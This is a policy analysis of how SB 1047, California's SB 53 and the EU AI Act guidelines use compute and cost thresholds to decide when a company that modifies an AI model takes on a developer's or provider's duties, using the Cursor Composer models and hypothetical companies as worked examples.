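|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Minimum figure for Kimi | 9 × 10^24 | $9 million |
| Composer 2 | Synopticon Research | 2.6 to 3.5 × 10^25 | $26–35 million |
| Composer 2.5 | Minimum figure for Kimi | 1.7 × 10^25 | $17 million |
| Composer 2.5 | elie | 5.7 × 10^25 | $57 million |

The estimates fall on both sides of the bill's limits of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. If Kimi K2.5 had been a covered model, Moonshot would have been responsible for Composer 2.5 under the lower estimate, and Cursor under the higher one. But Kimi K2.5 appears to have been far too small for SB 1047 to cover, and Composer 2.5 used fewer than 10^26 operations in total on every estimate, so neither company would have had duties under the bill.

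The 25 percent rule of June 2024 would have made it clearer who had done the work. If Robinson's statement describes computing power, Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot, so Composer 2 would not have been a derivative under that rule. An outsider can work this out from the proportions Cursor disclosed, but applying a fixed threshold requires totals that neither company has published. Cursor could have applied a fixed threshold using its own total, but it might have needed Moonshot's figures to calculate the percentage.

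The case also fits the drafters' assumption that anyone who heavily modified a model would be a company with tens of millions of dollars to spend. Cursor now plans to stop depending on somebody else's model and is training a much larger one from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing power as Composer 2.5. Even on the lower estimate for Composer 2.5, that would be about 2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the bill's threshold for a new model.

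### What should count as computing power and cost

SB 1047 depended on modifiers being able to count their computing operations, but modern training makes this harder. During reinforcement learning, Cursor had to generate many attempts at each task before using them to adjust the model's weights. Another company, Fireworks AI, helped run the model for these attempts, and Cursor ran the programming tasks on a separate system that could manage hundreds of thousands of virtual computers at once.

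The operations used to generate attempts arguably counted as fine-tuning under the bill, because the later adjustments depend on them, but a company close to the threshold could have argued that only the adjustments counted. The bill also did not specify how to treat the virtual computers.

Cursor also used 4-bit and 8-bit numbers for much of the work, instead of the 16-bit numbers common in training. The dollar figures in the table are probably too high, because lower-precision operations cost less.

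Another question is whether to count experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, companies use most of their research computing for work other than the final training of the models they release. If a modifier uses 2.5 × 10^25 operations on trial runs and 10^25 on the version it publishes, its total is 3.5 × 10^25. But SB 1047 referred to the fine-tuning that created the model, which most naturally means only the last 10^25.

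*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that regulators should count everything a developer spends on the way to the finished system. This includes trial runs, abandoned versions, data preparation, and the training of any "teacher" model whose answers the developer uses to train a new one. For example, the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model that helped to produce V3.

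They would allow two main exceptions. A developer would not have to count the training behind models and data that anyone can obtain for free, partly because the records are often poor. To stop companies from exploiting this, regulators might still count anything the developer had published in about the last six months. A developer could also leave out training that only made the model safer, such as teaching it to refuse criminal requests, if it could justify this to an auditor. Under SB 1047, by contrast, a modifier who spent enough on training a model to refuse more requests could have become its developer.

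Cursor would be a difficult case for the first exception. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, but Moonshot described Cursor's access to it through Fireworks as an "authorized commercial partnership". Casper and colleagues want developers to count what they obtain through purchases and partnerships. They also treat companies that formally partner to develop a model as one developer. A regulator would have to decide whether paying for hosted access to a free model means its original training counts.

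They also want exceeding either the compute limit or the cost limit to be enough, whereas SB 1047 required a modifier to exceed both. When both are required, a developer can choose training data that keeps it under one of the limits, because human-written data can be expensive but require no computing power, while machine-written data can be cheap but require a lot. On the lower estimate for Composer 2.5, Cursor spent $17 million on 1.7 × 10^25 operations. If the original had been a covered model, that would have been enough under their rule but not under the bill's.

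Casper and colleagues' rule would need a clearer definition of cost before it could measure the contribution that O'Brien and colleagues thought most important. Casper and colleagues exclude human labour from a model's development, yet give human-written data as an example of a high cost, so it is unclear whether the wages of an expert who writes training material would count. This question did not arise under SB 1047, which counted only computing costs.

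To make the counts practical, Casper and colleagues would accept reasonable estimates but require an itemised report explaining each one. They would also have regulators revise the standards and thresholds regularly, perhaps every three or six months. They note that modest further training can substantially change a highly capable model, so regulators may want a separate, lower threshold, as in SB 1047, for someone who starts from an open model already above the main one. They do not suggest how high that lower threshold should be.

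## How later laws assigned responsibility for modified models

California's next AI safety law, SB 53, gives a modifier duties only if the modifier itself uses more than 10^26 operations. Under the European Union's rule, a modifier generally becomes responsible once it uses more than a third as much computing power as the original training. A modification can therefore bring a full set of duties under one rule and none under the other.

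### What Newsom objected to

Newsom did not mention derivatives, fine-tuning or open-source models in his veto message, although the AI Alliance, Meta and Mozilla had all attacked the bill on those grounds. He thought that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether people used a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

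Both objections have consequences for modified models that Newsom did not discuss. SB 1047 would not have applied to someone who fine-tuned a small model on weapons data, because the original was never a covered model. A law based on the setting where a model is used would probably have placed duties on the hospital or bank that used it, even if they had not changed the weights.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should act before a catastrophe, but wanted the law to rest on more evidence. He commissioned a working group of academics and policy experts, which published its report in June 2025. Wiener then used SB 53, a bill already before the legislature, to carry out some of its recommendations. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. It still uses the threshold of 10^26 operations, despite Newsom's doubts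 about measuring danger by computing power.

### How SB 53 counts further training

SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, the bill took "a very light-touch approach" based on transparency. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law does not require independent audits or forbid developers to release dangerous models.

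SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model.

This settles a question that SB 1047 left open. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 5 × 10^25, the total is 1.4 × 10^26, which makes the model a frontier model. Changes in the price of computing between the two stages don't matter because SB 53 has no minimum training cost. The wording also seems to include the operations that generate a model's practice attempts during reinforcement learning, since it refers to "computing for" that training and not only to adjusting the weights.

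A frontier model does not always have a frontier developer, however. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on it to meet the threshold. Whether a modifier qualifies therefore depends on the computing power that modifier uses or intends to use. The table applies this definition to several modifications.

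| Operations in the original | Operations added | Who added them | Frontier developer of the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | The same company | That company |
| 9 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | Another company | Nobody |
| 1.1 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | Another company | Not the modifier |
| 10^24 | 10^27 | Another company | The modifier |

In the second row, the model is large enough for the law to apply, but neither company has performed 10^26 operations. The state could argue that the original run also counts toward the second company's total, since the definition of a frontier model includes it, but the words "the person has used" make that argument difficult. SB 1047 had the same gap for original models just below its threshold, and SB 53 extends it to those above the threshold. The modifier in the third row, whose modification cost $30 million, would have been a developer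 under SB 1047 but has no duties under SB 53 unless another model already makes it a frontier developer.

The committee described the definition slightly differently, as covering a person who has trained or plans to train a frontier model and "has access to" the necessary computing power. The statute's definition depends on how much computing power the person used or intended to use. A cloud company with large data centres that made only a small change to somebody else's model would therefore meet the committee's description but not the statute's definition.

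A specialised model may also fall outside the definition of a frontier model, which requires a model to be designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A company that spent 2 × 10^26 operations turning a general model into a narrow tool for designing proteins could argue that the result no longer qualified. SB 1047's definition of a covered model had no such requirement.

### What replaced the derivative category and the cost floor

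SB 53 contains neither. The only dollar figure that affects a developer's status is its revenue. A "large frontier developer" had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents and publish a short report when they release a model, with details such as its release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions. Only large frontier developers need a framework and summaries of their risk assessments.

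If a startup with $200 million in revenue retrained a published model using 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the computing would cost $120 million at the price implied by SB 1047. SB 1047 would have given the startup the full set of duties, regardless of its revenue. SB 53 makes it a frontier developer but lets it release the retrained model without publishing any assessment of catastrophic risk.

In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed the revenue test, set at $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller startups. Until then, the bill had defined a large developer only by computing power. By September the figure was $500 million, one of several changes that the committee attributed to concerns raised by opponents. In the law's findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies or models behind the frontier, which this definition leaves out, may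 pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

In its September discussion of who would have to comply, the committee did not explain why SB 53 had no category for derivatives. One likely reason is that the category was less necessary in SB 53, which imposes no duty of care like the one in SB 1047. That earlier bill required the original developer to take reasonable care to prevent harm from other people's copies, so it had to define which copies the duty covered.

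SB 53 also makes its thresholds harder to change. SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the number of operations. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology must recommend updates each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The department must consider whether people can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. A threshold based on the modifier's own operations makes it easier for modifiers to tell whether they are covered, because they don't need to know anything about the original model. It is harder for outsiders to check, since they rarely know how much computing power a company has used.

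### What the original developer still owes under SB 53

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that publishes its model's weights still has to consider what other people may do with them. The law defines releasing a model to include making it available for "modification, copying, or combination with other software". Its definition of catastrophic risk covers any foreseeable and material risk that releasing the model will materially contribute to a disaster. If the developer can foresee that someone else will remove the model's refusals, its framework may have to address that danger.

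Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not require the company to test for later modifications. The list of subjects an SB 53 framework must cover includes risk assessments, safeguards, outside evaluators and the security of unreleased weights, but not modifications by outsiders. A company might comply with a framework that contains little about them, although anyone could read the framework and point out the omission.

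SB 53 also covers a narrower range of harms than SB 1047. It would not cover the earlier example of a $600 million attack on a power grid if nobody was seriously hurt, because it requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It also counts a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and in the example a person carried out the attack.

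SB 53 closes the loophole in which a third party's cheaply altered copy of a model might have counted as another public source of dangerous information. Its exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available from a source "other than a foundation model". The law uses "foundation model" to mean a general-purpose model of any size.

SB 53's rule on reporting incidents is less clear. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 1047 limited this kind of duty to copies under the developer's control, but SB 53 does not. Company A might therefore have to report a catastrophe caused by a stranger's altered copy if the copy still counts as one of "its" models. Company A could argue that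 it gave up control of the copy when it published the weights.

A developer must also publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The statute does not define "substantially". Each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so the company making the change makes the first judgment.

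The law does not say the existing model must be the developer's own. Read literally, it would require a company that has already trained a frontier model to publish a report before releasing a substantially changed version of a competitor's open-weight model, even if the changes took only 10^24 operations. The duty applies because the company is already a frontier developer, so a startup that is not one could make the same changes without publishing a report. This difference may be an accident of drafting, but it places the duty on a company that already has to produce such reports.

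There is a similar question under New York's RAISE Act about how directly the original developer must have contributed to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares SB 53 with the New York act before its 2026 amendment, when harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That wording would have helped a company whose published model someone else had altered, because the company could have argued that the harm was possible but not probable when it released the weights. SB 53's standard is instead a "foreseeable and material" risk.

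### The European threshold of one third

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The Act states that people can modify one model into another, but does not specify when the modifier becomes the provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, specify when this happens.

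A modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or "systemic risk", the EU AI Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The European Commission treats it as a sign of such a change if the modification uses more than a third as much computing power as the original training did.

The Commission's draft of April 2025 set the threshold at a fixed number, about 3 × 10^21 operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. That much computation would cost $3,000 at SB 1047's implied price. After a month of public consultation, the Commission chose a proportion instead. California's drafters had made the opposite change in June 2024, when they replaced their 25 percent rule with a fixed number.

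The Commission's reason was also the best argument for California's percentage: the same new data take more operations to process on a larger model.

With the rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token, the share of computing power a modifier adds is:

(6 × weights × new tokens) ÷ (6 × weights × original tokens) = new tokens ÷ original tokens

In ordinary fine-tuning, where every weight changes, the number of weights cancels out of the European rule, and the modifier becomes the provider if they used more than a third as much data as the original developer. The rule therefore treats large and small models equally, as the Commission wanted, but sets a higher threshold for models trained on more data. Suppose two models have the same number of weights, but one was trained on 3 trillion tokens and the other on 15 trillion. A modifier who trains each on another 2 trillion tokens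 does the same work at the same cost, but becomes the provider of only the first.

That result has some justification, because a model that has already learned from more data may change less when trained on new data. But the calculation does not account for data quality, so the small, expensive collections of expert material that O'Brien and colleagues considered the main obstacle for an attacker would have almost no effect on it.

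The Commission also thought the original provider should not always be responsible for modifications above one third, because the provider "cannot reasonably foresee the change in systemic risk". The Assembly committee had raised the same doubt about SB 1047, but for fine-tuning far below the bill's threshold. The Commission's reasoning implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, yet the evidence on removing safeguards suggests that small modifications can matter a great deal.

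The one-third threshold is only indicative, so the European Commission could in principle treat someone as a provider after a smaller change that greatly increased a model's systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* suggests this is unlikely, since it says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed one third. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

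### Modifiers who do not know the original figure

SB 1047's 25 percent rule would have required the original developer to tell modifiers the limit. The European guidelines instead provide a substitute limit for a modifier who cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it.

If the original model poses systemic risk, the substitute threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations have the high-impact capabilities associated with such risk. For other general-purpose models, the substitute threshold is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, reaching these thresholds would cost about $3.3 million and $33,000, respectively.

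These substitute limits are usually much stricter than the real ones. If training the original model took 3 × 10^26 operations, the real limit is a third of that, 10^26, which is 30 times the substitute limit. A modifier that doesn't know the original figure can therefore become responsible for work that would otherwise leave it with no duties.

This gives modifiers a good reason to estimate the original model's training compute, and the guidelines include methods for doing so. Anyone with the weights can count the model's parameters, so the main unknown is often the amount of training data. Providers must record their computing resources in the documentation they keep for regulators. The Commission's list of what they must give companies that build on their models includes information about the training data but does not mention total training compute.

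### What a European modifier has to do

For most general-purpose models, a modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification, not how the original model was built. The technical documentation describes the changes, and the copyright policy and public summary of training data cover only the new data. A modifier based outside the EU generally also has to appoint a representative there.

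If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the modifier's duties are much heavier. The modifier has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and misuse. The exemptions for open-source models do not apply. The FAQ says modifiers only have to document their changes, which is misleading for these models, the ones most like SB 1047's covered models.

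The guidelines also address some situations that SB 1047 left unclear, such as when an AI company fine-tunes a model for a customer on the company's own servers. The Commission decides case by case which of them made the modification, and control of the weights may be an important factor. That factor would favor treating the AI company as the modifier, even if the customer supplied the data and paid for the work.

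When several organisations develop a model together, the coordinator is usually the provider, although the whole group can be. This gives open-source projects a clearer starting point than SB 1047's phrase "acting in concert". But the section on modifiers does not cover unrelated people modifying a model one after another. Three modifiers who each add a fifth of the original compute together exceed one third, though none does so alone.

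The Commission expected few modifications to exceed the threshold at first and said its approach might change as the technology developed. Its power to enforce the rules on model providers began on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU also amended the AI Act that summer, but the most significant change, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), was a delay to the rules for high-risk AI systems, which are separate from the duties of model providers.

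The Commission's draft procedural rules of October 2026 would let it extend the time it has to impose a fine. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limitation period, up to a maximum of ten years. A modifier relying on having stayed below one third would therefore be wise to keep its computing records for at least ten years.

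### One modification under three rules

Suppose Company A trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. Company H modifies it with another 5 × 10^25 operations, a sixth of the original amount, and releases the result in California and the EU. At the price of computing power implied by SB 1047, Company A spent $300 million and Company H spent $50 million. Company H has not trained any other large model.

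| Rule | Limit for Company H | Has H exceeded it? | Who answers for the modified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | Yes | Company H |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations of its own | No | Nobody specifically |
| EU, original compute known or estimated | More than 10^26 operations | No | Company H does not become the provider |
| EU, original compute unknown | More than about 3.3 × 10^24 operations | Yes | Company H |

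SB 1047 would have given Company H the full duties of a developer, and Company A would no longer have had the main duties for that version.

Under SB 53, Company H has no duties as a frontier developer. Company A has to publish information about its own model and, if its revenue is high enough, about the catastrophic risks of releasing it. Nobody has to publish a report on Company H's version, even if $50 million of training has made it much more capable. But if Company H is already a frontier developer because of another model, it has to report on a substantial modification.

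In Europe, Company A remains the provider of its original model and has to manage that model's systemic risks. The guidelines suggest that Company A should be able to foresee the effects of a modification of this size, but they do not explicitly make it responsible for everything Company H's version does. If Company H could neither know nor estimate the original training compute, it would have exceeded the substitute limit 15 times over and would have the full duties for a model with systemic risk.

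The rules give the same result for very large and very small modifications. Company H would be responsible under all of them if it used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and under none if it used 2 × 10^25 and could estimate the original model's compute. For this original model, the rules give different results for modifications that cost between $30 million and $100 million.

That range depends on the size of the original model. For a model trained with just over 10^26 operations, the European limit is about 3.3 × 10^25, close to SB 1047's. For one trained with 10^27, it is about 3.3 × 10^26, more than three times SB 53's limit and eleven times SB 1047's. The limit under California's abandoned 25 percent rule would also have risen with the size of the original. That rule would have left Company A responsible for Company H's version too, because the limit for an original trained with 3 × 10^26 operations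 would have been 7.5 × 10^25.

### Whether SB 1047 influenced the later rules

The committee wrote in September 2025 that SB 53 drew inspiration from SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the working group's report. The two California bills also share an author, the figure of 10^26 operations, and exclusions for public information and combined software. But none of this shows that SB 1047's treatment of modifiers shaped SB 53's rule, which dropped the derivative category and the separate fine-tuning threshold.

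The evidence that the European rule drew on SB 1047 is much weaker. Its threshold of one third is close to the 25 percent in California's draft of 5 June 2024, and closer still to the 30 percent that SB 1047's fixed threshold represented for the smallest covered models. The Commission's officials could easily have read the California bill, which had been public for more than a year. However, the guidelines' section on modifiers does not mention SB 1047. It relies on the AI Act and on the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a substantially overhauled product may count as new.
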